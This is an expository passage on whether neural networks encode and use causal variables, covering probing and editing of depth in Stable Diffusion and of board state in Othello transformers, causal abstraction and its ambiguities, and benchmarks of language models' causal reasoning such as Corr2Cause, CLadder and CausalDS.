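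Huang and colleagues found the most geometry in the strongest video generators, so the result above doesn't show that prediction in general removes geometry. Within those generators, geometry was clearest in the middle layers, since the late layers specialise in producing pixels. Both findings fit the view that a network represents a variable where its task needs it. A probe may recover much less geometry from a different part of the network, or from a network trained on a slightly different prediction task.

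### Hidden surfaces and single measurements

A depth map covers only the surfaces that the camera can see. *Zero-Shot Novel Depth Synthesis Using 3D Foundation Models Scene Representations* (2026) extends probing to the surfaces behind them, such as the wall behind a cupboard. A probe on VGGT's features placed 71.7% of the depths within a factor of 1.25 of the true value. Always guessing the average depths achieved 56.4%, so the features contributed a modest gain of about 15 points. VGGT also learned from 3D data, so the result suggests what such training can add, not what plain prediction discovers.

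*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) probes frozen features for continuous measurements of a whole picture, rather than the depth of each pixel or the answer to a yes-or-no question, and reports that the features encode these measurements. It also describes Feat2GS, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues that turns frozen features into a scene made of many small coloured blobs, so that shape can be tested separately from texture. Testing them separately is useful because a reconstruction with convincing colours can look right even when its shape is wrong.

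Image generators can also output geometry. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners* (2026), a generator called Vision Banana draws a depth map as a coloured picture, and a fixed code converts the colours to distances in metres. People chose that code, so the generator had to learn it somehow, and good depth maps alone do not show how much geometry it represented before it learned the code.

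### What the rest of the network does with the variable

A probe can find depth in a network that does not use it, just as an animal classifier can rely on colour even though its features also encode shape. Only intervening on the features can show whether the network relies on depth. Researchers have done this in a diffusion model by editing its internal representation of depth.

Success with several probes does not mean that the variables are separate, either. Let the first feature be the sum of brightness and distance and the second be distance alone,

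$$f_1=\text{brightness}+\text{distance},\qquad f_2=\text{distance}.$$

One linear probe recovers distance exactly as $f_2$, and another recovers brightness exactly as $f_1-f_2$. An engineer might therefore try to move the object one unit farther away by adding 1 to $f_2$, but this also lowers the brightness probe's output by 1, as if the lamp had dimmed. When the object really moves one unit farther away, both features rise by 1. The direction used to read a variable can therefore differ from the direction that changes it, and data collected without intervening on the scene reveal only the first with certainty.

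Relations between variables are even harder to probe. Suppose that in every picture used for probing, a lamp on the left casts a shadow to the right, and the shadow's length depends on the lamp's height. Probes for the lamp and the shadow may both succeed, but neither tests whether the network represents that raising the lamp shortens the shadow, while painting over the shadow doesn't affect the lamp.

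Evidence on lighting is thin and consists mostly of examples. Zhan and colleagues showed Stable Diffusion filling in a missing part of a photograph with a shadow that fits the direction of the light. *Unified 3D Scene Understanding Through Physical World Modeling* (2026) presents a model that predicts how a scene looks after an object moves. In many cases the shadow moves with the object and the highlights shift correctly, but in some the shading is incomplete. The developers attribute this to the model's size and the limited variety of lighting in its training data, and expect scale to fix both. They may be right, but they show selected pictures and report no error rate. The light source also stays fixed in these pictures, so we cannot tell from them what the model would do if someone moved it.

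## Testing whether a model uses the variables it encodes

A probe can read a variable that the network never uses. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) build a small network in which this happens and conclude that probing cannot measure which variables a network uses.

To measure that, researchers change the variable inside the network. If a linear probe reads $\hat y=w\cdot h+b$ from the activations $h$, the smallest change that moves the reading by $\Delta$ is

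$$h'=h+\frac{\Delta}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w,$$

because then $w\cdot h'+b=\hat y+\Delta$. The researcher overwrites $h$ with $h'$, lets the remaining layers run as usual, and checks whether the output changes as it should. When the probe is not linear, the researcher changes $h$ in many small steps, each of which brings the reading closer to its target.

The rest of the output should stay the same. If increasing a cow's encoded distance also turns it into a horse in the output, the direction encodes more than distance. If the edit changes nothing, the network may not use the variable, or a later layer may have restored the old value from another copy. Any large edit changes the output somehow, so it also helps to compare the result with edits of the same size in random directions.

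### Moving objects inside an image generator

Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, edited depth in the first version of Stable Diffusion, which had learned from pictures without depth information. They labelled generated pictures with the depth estimator MiDaS and trained linear probes on 246 of them. On 371 other pictures, the probes' average error was about 0.5, compared with at least 0.95 for probes on an untrained network of the same design. (MiDaS estimates relative depth, so these errors are not in metres.)

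For each of the 371 pictures, which were 512 pixels wide, they made five target depth maps by shifting the original map 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically. They kept the prompt and the initial noise, and changed the activations during the first three of 15 denoising steps to make the probes' readings match the target. The model then finished the picture, and MiDaS estimated its depth. Over 1,855 edits, the median error between the new picture's depth and the target was 0.63, compared with 1.02 between the original picture's depth and the target.

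The no-edit figure controls for the resemblance between a shifted map and the original. A room still has a near floor and a far wall after a shift, so the two maps partly match without any edit to the network. The figure does not control for the disturbance an edit causes. Two unrelated depth maps with the same average and a standard deviation of 1 have an error of $\sqrt2$, or 1.41, between them, but a flat map at that average has an error of only 1 against either. An edit that merely flattened the scene could therefore lower the error without moving anything. Random edits of equal size would have tested this, but Chen and colleagues report none.

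Another of their results makes flattening an unlikely explanation. They edited the outline of the main object and measured its overlap with the target outline (twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas). The median overlap was 0.69 with the edit and 0.46 without it, so the objects moved towards their targets.

The remaining depth error is large, at 62% of the error without editing. But the probes' depth estimates are off by about 0.5 even for unedited pictures, so an edit that made the probe's output match the target exactly could still miss the target depth by that much. If 0.5 is treated as the lowest achievable error, the edits achieved roughly three quarters of the possible improvement. Chen and colleagues did not measure whether colours, lighting and object identity stayed the same, so the evidence that the model uses its depth representation is stronger than the evidence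 that this representation contains only depth.

The timing also suggests that the model uses depth to determine the picture's layout. The probes recovered the layout of a hotel room at the fifth denoising step, while MiDaS could not recover it from the noisy picture until the eleventh. Edits made late in denoising could no longer move the main object.

### A board that nobody described

Othello gives a cleaner test because its rules determine exactly what an edit should do. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on 20 million random games. Its input was a list of moves such as "A4", with no board and no rules. The move it ranked highest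 was illegal only 0.01% of the time. When they excluded all games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, from the training data, the error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

A non-linear probe classified each square as black, white or empty with an error as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Li and colleagues then chose a square, changed the activations until the probe's output for that square changed to a different disc, and compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. They had to repeat the edit in five successive layers because the next layer partly restored the original disc.

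For an altered board with $N$ legal moves, the error count is the number of illegal moves among the network's top $N$ predictions plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 without an edit. Each wrong move counts twice, once as an inclusion and once as an omission, so at least 94% of boards had no errors. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was lower still, at 0.06. Stored associations between game histories and moves do not easily explain this result, because no history leads to such a board.

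Linear probes for black and white had error rates of at least 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network represents whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than its colour. Write $m=1$ for "mine" and $-1$ for "yours", and $t=1$ when Black is to move and $-1$ when White is. A disc's colour is then $m\,t$, and no weighted sum of $m$ and $t$ equals their product. A linear probe for "mine", "yours" and "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time, and adding a single direction to the activations at each layer changed the network's representation of a disc, with an average of 0.10 errors.

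A probe can therefore miss a variable because the researcher divides the world differently from the network. Probes also succeed more easily than one might expect. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that the same kind of linear probe works even on an Othello network with one layer. The probe readings are evidence about the network's computation because of the edits.

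Even so, the board is only part of the computation. From about the thirtieth move, the network often gets all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the complete board right. By then few squares are empty and many of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough to predict the moves. Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the network's encoded board in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still matched the edited board, with 0.112 errors on average, so the board can control these predictions even though the network may not need it to make them.

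### Swapping part of a sum

Geiger and colleagues test a hypothesis about a whole computation instead of a single variable. Suppose a network adds three digits $x$, $y$ and $z$, and we suspect that it first computes $x+y$ and stores the result at location $L$. To test this, we run the network on $(1,2,3)$ and on $(4,5,6)$. We then run it on $(1,2,3)$ again, but replace the activations at $L$ with those from the $(4,5,6)$ run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should output $4+5+3=12$ instead of 6. This replacement, called an interchange intervention, uses only activations that the network itself produced, though in a new combination.

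A single swap is weak evidence of what $L$ holds. If $L$ held $y+z$, the same swap would also give 12, as $1+5+6$. Using $(4,7,9)$ as the second input distinguishes the hypotheses better.

| What $L$ supplies to the rest of the network | Output for $(1,2,3)$ after the swap |
|---|---|
| $x+y$ | 14 |
| $x+z$ | 15 |
| $y+z$ | 17 |
| $x+y+z$ | 20 |
| Nothing | 6 |

If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, and similar swaps work for the algorithm's other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler causal model whose interventions match interventions on groups of neurons. This example has a million ordered pairs of inputs, so researchers usually test a sample and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that give the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives the formal definitions, including for variables spread over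 many neurons. An algorithm can also match a network only partially. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) illustrates this with a copy of GPT-2 small, an early language model, fine-tuned to add three numbers.

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to the pretrained model BERT on a difficult task with sentence pairs full of words like "every" and "no". A tree-shaped algorithm generated the correct answers. After fine-tuning, BERT got 88.5% right on the hardest version, and swaps showed that it partly followed the tree. An older type of network trained from scratch got 46.3% and showed no such structure. This gives some support to the case for scaling, although the two networks also differ in design.

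### When too many explanations pass

The result in the table is ambiguous, because swapping $L$ would also give 14 if $L$ held $x$ and $y$ as separate numbers and a later layer added them. Ruling this out requires looking for a part of $L$ that changes only $x$ when swapped.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, measured the extent of such ambiguity in a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They trained it on exclusive-or, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network can compute this as "either but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Both candidate algorithms they tested passed the swap test perfectly, with 159 different ways of matching their variables to neurons. Starting from the network instead of from candidate algorithms, they found 85 parts that each did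 the whole task alone, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per part.

Such a network is an extreme case because, apart from noise, it has only four possible inputs. That gives 16 pairs to test, compared with a million for the sum of three digits. But enlarging the network made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of matches the swap test found rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four tasks. That fits the idea that varied training constrains what a network computes, but nobody can check this in a large language model by listing every explanation.

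Méloux and colleagues also consider the reply that having several explanations does no harm if each predicts and controls the network. They cite a dispute in which Makelov and others warned that an edit may activate a dormant pathway that the network does not normally use. Wu and others replied, among other things, that the edit still gives control. They can both be right, because a dormant pathway may be enough for steering a model but is not enough to support the encoding claim, which is about how the model works without edits.

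Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic problem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To find a variable spread over many neurons, researchers often train a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. They train it until swapping a few of these coordinates gives the output predicted by the algorithm being tested. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, almost any algorithm passes this test in almost any network that solves the task. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves enough information to identify the input and can produce every output.

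This can happen, for example, with a network that has memorised all 1,000 sums of three digits. A sufficiently complicated map can recover the two inputs from their activations, add $x'+y'$ to $z$, and output activations that lead to the memorised answer 14. The swap then succeeds because the map does the addition, even though the network never computes $x+y$.

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and such a map may be extremely overfitted. So Sutter and colleagues also trained maps and tested them on new examples. In one task, a language model has to complete a text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With complicated maps, untrained language models matched a simple algorithm for the task with 100% accuracy, although these models cannot do the task. With linear maps, the match improved roughly as the model learned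 the task, and became nearly perfect only in the fully trained model. Restricting the map to linear functions therefore keeps the test informative, but it assumes that the network stores the variable linearly.

The objection applies less to the depth and Othello experiments. The researchers trained the probe only to read a variable, and they tested separately whether editing that variable changed the output as expected, a test the probe could fail. However, they did choose some details, such as which layers to edit, by what worked best. Sutter and colleagues instead trained their map directly to produce the right output. Chen and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues also used linear probes, which can compute much less on their own than nonlinear ones.

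Defenders of causal abstraction accept the theorem. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) agrees that every network implements every algorithm if the translation between them is unconstrained. One remedy it considers is an independent account of what an activation represents, which would rule out many translations before any swapping. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also accepts that the translations are not unique, and requires representations to be readable by linear maps of limited size.

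### What a causal claim needs

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026) brought the dispute directly into causal representation learning. It sorts claims about networks by the evidence they need. A probe supports a claim about association, and an edit supports a claim about the average effect of that edit on the tested inputs. Neither shows that the probed or edited part is necessary, or that it is the only part that could produce the effect. For instance, steering a model towards politeness shows that the edit can control politeness, but the same edit may also change several other things.

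A review of 186 claims in 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. That figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it reflects careless wording as much as mistaken conclusions.

Joshi and colleagues' most demanding category is the counterfactual question of whether a particular output would have been different without a particular component. This is easier to answer for a network than for a patient who took a drug, because one can run the same input again with the component removed, but nobody can rerun the illness without the drug. Geiger and colleagues stressed in 2021 that networks are closed systems in which everything is observable. But "removing" a component can mean setting its activations to zero, to their average, or to their values on another input, and the answers may differ. Joshi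 and colleagues are right that researchers must say which they mean, though this is a smaller obstacle than the one doctors face.

They propose applying the theory of CRL to the activations of pretrained models. Suppose all the cheerful texts available are about holidays and all the gloomy ones are about work. No method can then separate mood from topic without further assumptions, but researchers can use the theory to work out in advance which texts to collect, such as gloomy texts about holidays. Explicit causal methods would therefore be useful even if pretraining has already produced good features, contrary to the added-value claim. Their supporting examples are mostly failures of existing methods under new conditions. They also cite a 2026 result by Miller and others, in which a training penalty inspired by independent causal mechanisms reduced interference between edited features.

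Nanda and others made a pragmatic argument in 2025 that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen practical tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that such success carries over only if the task rules out explanations that would work on it but fail elsewhere. A pragmatist can respond by testing the edit elsewhere, which is often easier than showing that a theorem's assumptions hold, but this isn't possible for conditions that nobody can yet sample.

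### An edit to the network is not an edit to the world

In the stork example, a network might store the stork count $X$ and forecast births as $X/2$. Raising the stored count from 0 to 2 would then raise the forecast from 0 to 1. Every swap would confirm that the network uses the stored count by halving it, with no interference from other pathways. But if economic development drives both stork numbers and births, releasing storks leaves expected births at 0. Swap experiments can therefore give perfect results even when the network wrongly predicts the effect of $do(X=2)$, which is an intervention on the country rather than the network. They provide evidence about the encoding claim but hardly any about the intervention claim.

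When researchers know the rules that generated the data, they can compare the causal relations inside a model with those in the world. In Othello, the board determines the legal moves, and edits to the network's encoded board show that its predictions depend on that encoding in the same way. The network learned this relation through predictive training because the game records, unlike the records of storks and births, contain enough information to determine it.

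*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes a world model as a mapping of a world, ideally one that preserves its structure. By that standard, the network must also represent how each move changes the board. Nanda and colleagues found some evidence that it does, in the form of a direction in the network's activations that represents whether the latest move flipped a disc. When they subtracted this direction for one disc, the network's predictions came closer to those for a board without that flip, averaging 0.486 errors compared with 1.686 without the edit. A harder test would alter a disc, continue the game for ten moves, and check whether every later capture follows from the altered board. Other researchers have tested for world models using taxi routes and planetary orbits.

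The relevant structure for the image generator is how depth affects a scene. Chen and colleagues inserted a second object into some depth maps and moved it farther away. In one example the object became smaller in the picture, as perspective requires, but they had already shrunk it in the target map. In two others the object became blurred. The map had not specified blur, so the generator must have supplied the connection between distance and focus.

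To test whether a generator represents that a lamp's height determines the length of a shadow, and not the reverse, we would have to edit each variable separately. A generator that had learned only that high lamps and short shadows go together might change the other variable whichever one we edited.

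## Testing what language models know about cause and effect

Editing a network's encoding of depth or of a game board shows how the network works, but not whether its predictions about the world are right. Predictions are easier to check in language models, because a researcher can ask what would happen if someone took a particular action, but it is harder to work out where a correct answer came from.

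### Three questions

A language model can answer the question "Does altitude affect temperature, or does temperature affect altitude?" just by recalling a causal fact that people have written down many times.

Some questions require a model to infer causes from evidence, such as "In a closed system of three variables, A and B are independent, and each of them correlates with C. Does A cause C?" The answer is yes. If C caused A or B, then A and B would normally be correlated too, so A and B must both cause C.

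One way to test a language model is to ask about the effect of an intervention in a system that no training text describes. For example: "A timer in a new machine is on half the time. While it is on, it runs a lamp and a fan, and otherwise both are off. Somebody switches the lamp on by hand at a random moment. How likely is the fan to be running?" The answer is 50%, because switching the lamp on by hand doesn't affect the timer, even though the machine's records show the fan running whenever the lamp is lit.

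In *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) judged that the language models of the time could answer questions from existing causal knowledge, much as a group of experts would, but could not yet discover new knowledge or give answers precise enough for high-stakes decisions.

### Choosing the cause from two names

The best-known optimistic result concerns recall. Emre Kıcıman, Robert Ness and others reported in 2023 that language models did very well on the Tübingen pairs, a test of deciding which variable causes the other in 108 pairs, such as altitude and temperature. Statistical methods use measurements of both variables, whereas the language models received only the names.

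This ability is useful because an analyst usually has to draw a causal graph from background knowledge before estimating an effect, and a language model can supply much of that knowledge quickly.

Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, deny that success on the Tübingen pairs shows causal understanding. They note that the dataset's makers do not guarantee all the answers, and that a model can get altitude and temperature right from an encyclopedia article. They also question what a correct answer means for odder pairs, such as the week of a measurement and the protein content of a cow's milk. But the milk example could also support the opposite view, since a model could answer it without having read anything about milk, from the general rule that nothing that happens to a cow can change the date.

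### The parrots argument

Language models answer some causal questions correctly, although a theorem seems to rule out causal knowledge in any model, however large, that only learns to predict recorded data. According to the theorem, purely observational data cannot determine the answers to causal questions without added causal assumptions, as the records of storks and births illustrate. Willig, Zečević and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Can Foundation Models Talk Causality?* that language models can answer some of these questions because their training data contain statements of the causal assumptions. They called this a loophole in the theorem.

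Zečević and colleagues made this precise with an example about chocolate. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, presumably because wealth increases both. In a simplified version, three fair coins $E_1$, $E_2$ and $E_3$ each come up 0 or 1, and $E_3$ stands for wealth. A country eats a lot of chocolate ($X=1$) if $E_1$ and $E_3$ are both 1, and has many laureates ($Y=1$) if $E_2$ and $E_3$ are both 1. Then

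$$P(Y{=}1\mid X{=}1)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(Y{=}1\mid do(X{=}1))=P(Y{=}1)=\tfrac14.$$

A second causal model could have a single variable $W$, whose value is the causal graph of the first, as an article might describe it. Anyone who reads $W$ learns that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, so handing out chocolate leaves the probability at one quarter. Zečević and colleagues call the second model a meta SCM because ordinary observations of it answer questions about interventions in another SCM.

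"Causal Parrots: Large Language Models May Talk Causality But Are Not Causal" conjectures that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, the training data contained the fact and repeating it was the best way to reduce the training loss. Such a model would be a "causal parrot".

"Causal Parrots" conjectures that language models answer causal questions by reciting causal facts from their training text. Its experiments are compatible with this conjecture but do little to test it. They asked GPT-3, GPT-4 and two other models about simple physics, chains of causes and six known causal graphs. The paper counts correct answers as recited facts and wrong ones as a sign that the models recite unreliably, so hardly any result could have counted against the conjecture. It acknowledges that the experiments could neither identify the texts behind the answers nor show that repeating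 them was optimal.

One of their own results is awkward for the conjecture. Some questions described chains of invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" and asked whether one caused another. GPT-3 got none of the six right and GPT-4 got all of them, though no encyclopedia has an entry on Quabs. A defender could reply that GPT-4 was repeating a rule found in textbooks, that the cause of a cause is also a cause. But most people would call it reasoning to apply a general rule to a new case. If the conjecture allows that, it no longer rules out competence. (Six short questions don't establish much competence either.)

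The argument now supports only a warning about familiar subjects, where correct answers alone cannot distinguish recall from reasoning. The older models' behavior was consistent with recalling phrases. GPT-3 drew noticeably different causal graphs when the researchers changed only the wording of the question, and another model did so when they replaced "age" with "aging".

### Experiments written down

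The limits on ordinary observational data don't carry over directly to text, because the passages a language model learns to predict can include the results of interventions. A table of who wore shorts and who bought ice cream cannot show how giving away shorts would affect ice cream sales, but a newspaper report on a randomised giveaway can.

Text also explains methods. A statistics textbook describes how to adjust for a confounder, and a reader who learns the method can apply it to a system the textbook never mentions. So text could in principle support all three abilities, including answering the question about the lamp and the fan.

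But text is biased, and a model trained to predict it has to reproduce false statements as well as true ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 articles about a remedy report that people who take it recover more often, and the other 20 report randomised trials that found no effect. If a model that predicts well is given the start of a typical article about the remedy, its continuation will usually favour the remedy. If the article begins "In a randomised trial", the same model should predict no effect. The model has access to the causal fact in both cases, but whether its output includes that fact depends on the wording of the prompt. If nobody has run a trial, the corpus contains no trial result to repeat.

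### Causal puzzles about letters

One way to keep models from recalling answers is to remove familiar content from the questions. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 questions about variables named A, B, C and so on. Each question gives the correlations and independences among two to six variables, with no hidden variables, and the model has to decide whether a proposed causal relation follows. Schölkopf, a leading advocate of causal representation learning, was a co-author.

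A program determines the right answers by finding every causal graph that fits the listed statistics and accepting a relation only if it holds in all of them. For example, suppose A, B and C are all correlated with each other, but A and C are independent once B is known. The graphs $A\rightarrow B\rightarrow C$, $A\leftarrow B\leftarrow C$ and $A\leftarrow B\rightarrow C$ all fit. "A directly causes B" is true only in the first, so it does not follow from the statistics.

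Only about 15% of the relations in the test set are valid, so a model could get 85% right by rejecting everything. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score,

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of accepted relations that are valid and $R$ is the share of valid relations that the model accepts. GPT-4 scored 29.1%, and the best of 17 models, a small one called BART, scored 33.4%. Random answers would score 20.4%, but that is a generous comparison for GPT-4. Accepting every relation gives $P=0.152$ and $R=1$, and so a score of 26.4%.

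Fine-tuning raised the best score to 94.7%, but that model's score fell to 55.5% when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposed relations and to 67.9% when they renamed the variables using letters from the other end of the alphabet. The model had evidently learned to rely a good deal on specific phrases and letters, much as other language models use a question's grammar to infer its topic.

Later models did much better without fine-tuning. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, tested OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard method of causal discovery that first links every pair of variables, then removes the links that the independences rule out, and finally works out the directions of the remaining links. With this prompt, o3-mini scored 66.3% and DeepSeek-R1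 64.6%. Dividing the algorithm into four prompts, with the result of each passed to the next, raised the scores to 83.8% and 79.8%.

*Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a similar series of subquestions helped five language models. Unlike the fine-tuned models, these five kept the improvement when the variables were renamed or the wording changed.

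These scores show that language models can carry out a causal algorithm in words, with some mistakes. They don't show that a model would have chosen the algorithm on its own, because the researchers supplied it. The success also isn't due to pretraining alone, since DeepSeek-R1's developers used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason. That goes beyond the simple predictive objective that supporters of scaling have in mind. An ordinary computer program can also answer every question in Corr2Cause correctly, since one produced the answers.

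CausalProbe-2024 takes another approach to the problem of recall, using content meant to be absent from the models' training data. The benchmark's paper, *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), acknowledges that this absence cannot be fully confirmed, since the content is still part of human knowledge and the models may have read something comparable. Even brand-new text would have this weakness, because a report on last week's flood describes the same causes as reports on earlier floods.

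### Causal arithmetic and its shortcuts

In 2023, Zhijing Jin and others also released CLadder, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about causal graphs with numbers attached. The standard set has 10,112 questions of three kinds, which *CRAwDAD* (2025) illustrates with students and coffee. Some ask about association (do students who drink more coffee get better marks?), some about intervention (would their marks improve if somebody made them drink it?) and some about counterfactuals (would Bob have got a lower mark without his coffee?). As *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out, every question supplies the causal graph and the numbers needed to answer it. CLadder therefore tests whether a model can do a causal calculation, not whether it can work out which graph is right.

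The CLadder paper concluded that language models might still be far from reasoning reliably about causes, and the early models scored only slightly above chance. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) used CLadder's program to generate 9,866 new questions and tested models from several years. GPT-3.5 got 55.5% right and the GPT-4 of June 2023 got 71.0%. GPT-5.5 got 81.4% when it answered directly and 94.7% when it reasoned first.

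GPT-5.5 scored 94.1% on versions of CLadder with nonsense words and 95.2% on versions in which causes work against common sense, so reciting everyday facts cannot explain the 94.7%.

Clarke and colleagues suspect another kind of recall. CLadder's questions have been on the web since 2023, so newer models may have learned quirks of the program that generated them. For example, many questions about interventions give the chance of an outcome without a treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment would make the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers nearly always gives the right answer, whatever the graph. These questions therefore cannot show whether a model answers correctly when the association and the effect differ, as they do for the lamp and the fan.

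To test how well a model can score by using such quirks, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple kind of classifier, on surface features such as the question's length, a few key phrases and some of the probabilities. It got 86.8% of the questions right. The table compares it with two language models on three of CLadder's ten question types.

| | Random forest | GPT-5.5, direct | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
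|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average effect of an intervention | 96.8% | 96.2% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 56.9% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactuals | 48.6% | 70.1% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 81.4% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns, but their table only partly supports this. The simplest pattern is in the collider-bias questions, which concern the misleading correlation that appears between two causes when one looks only at cases with a particular effect. The answer depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or if it does not. A model that had learned CLadder's patterns should find these questions the easiest, yet GPT-5.6 Sol got 30% of them wrong. On deterministic counterfactuals, where the outcome follows from fixed rules, the random forest did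 no better than guessing, while both reasoning models got over 93%. These surface features can't explain the reasoning models' scores, though a language model could have learned subtler patterns than a random forest can.

They also deleted parts of the questions. Deleting the description of the causal graph and its background lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted some or all of the probabilities, which makes the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance.

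This is strong evidence that the questions can be answered without all the information they provide, but weaker evidence about how the models answer the complete questions. If two numbers are enough to answer a question, a competent reasoner doesn't need the graph either. And someone without the numbers can still guess from the story, since the effects in many of CLadder's stories run in a consistent direction.

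Two other findings are more damaging. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but almost never after the researchers removed "hard" from "hard-working", which is irrelevant to the calculation. On CounterBench, a separate benchmark of counterfactual questions about abstract variables, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 50% with or without reasoning, which is no better than guessing. The random forest, trained only on CLadder, got 79.1%. A general skill in counterfactual reasoning should have carried over to CounterBench. However, the format may be partly responsible for the low scores, because every untuned language model in the comparison, from one with three billion parameters to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%. Clarke and colleagues used a prompt that asked for one-word answers, and testing other prompts would show how much that matters.

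### Estimating effects in invented systems

*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) addresses the question about the machine more directly. For each test, a program creates a new SCM, generates a table of data from it, and has a language model write a story that fits the SCM's causal graph. The model under test receives the story and the data, and can write and run code but not use the internet. It has to work out what can be learned from the data, estimate the effect if possible, and abstain if not.

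In one scene, farmers get a subsidy for irrigating. Whether they irrigate depends on the subsidy and on how easily water passes through their soil, which nobody has measured. Irrigation increases erosion, but the soil affects erosion too. As in the stork example, a hidden cause affects both variables, but here the story mentions it. The model has to identify which recorded variables an analyst must not adjust for, or recognise that no adjustment would work.

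On an exam of 100 tasks, repeated three times, GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the roughly 34 tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, including those where a model should abstain. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4% and GPT-5.5 passed 81.0%. On numerical estimates, Astra's typical error, on a scale adjusted to each task, was 0.084, slightly higher than the 0.080 of GLM 5.3, an open model, and lower than GPT-5.5's 0.223.

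This is better evidence for the intervention claim than any score on CLadder. The systems did not exist before the test, so the models cannot have memorised the effects, and each effect comes from a known SCM. Some stories use cause-effect pairs familiar from the real world, so Leban and colleagues also replaced the stories and variable names while leaving the rest unchanged. The results were stable.

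The success still depends on somebody having described in the story which variables influence which, so the model doesn't have to discover the graph from the data. Without the story, the table on irrigation would be consistent with several graphs. A model that adjusts for the right variables is also using an explicit causal method that statisticians developed. Supporters of scaling can fairly claim that pretraining helped the model learn the method, but the result doesn't make the method unnecessary.

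### Learning to experiment by reading

When neither the text nor the data determine an effect, the remaining option is to experiment. A model may be able to learn how to do this from a fixed corpus, even though it never acts during training, because the corpus can contain other people's experiments.

A network can learn a strategy for finding causes from records of someone else's experiments, before it has run any of its own. For example, an engineer might be given a thousand machines, each with three levers, one of which rings a bell. On each machine, the engineer tries the levers in turn until the bell rings and then keeps pulling the lever that worked. A network learns to predict the engineer's logs. If it then controls a new machine by doing whatever it predicts the engineer would do, it will also try the levers in turn and settle on the right one.

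However, the logs have to show the engineer's search. Suppose the engineer could read a label naming the right lever and pulled only that one, but the logs left out the label. A network trained on these logs will pick a lever at random and be wrong two times in three. It won't have learned what to do after a wrong pick, because the logs contain no failed pulls. The label is a hidden cause of both the engineer's choice and the bell ringing.

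*Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) reports that networks can learn such strategies from passive data in several settings, particularly when the data include explanations. This supports the case for scaling, because written accounts of experiments often explain why the experimenter took each step. However, the paper leaves open whether the result would hold in practice without its simplifying assumptions, and acknowledges that confounding remains a problem for passive learners. It also predicts that models trained further in an active setting will develop more robust strategies than purely passive ones.

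Word order raises a separate difficulty, because a network can make good predictions from cause to effect or from effect to cause. If a passage mentions rain before umbrellas, the network predicts the umbrellas from their cause, but if the order is reversed, it predicts the rain from its effect.

This complicates attempts to find causal models in how a network relates words. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) interprets the last attention layer of a GPT model, which combines information from different positions in the text, as a separate set of SCMs for each sequence. Their variables are tokens, the words or word pieces that make up the text. An arrow from "umbrella" to "rain" may therefore correctly describe how the network predicts, even though umbrellas don't cause rain.

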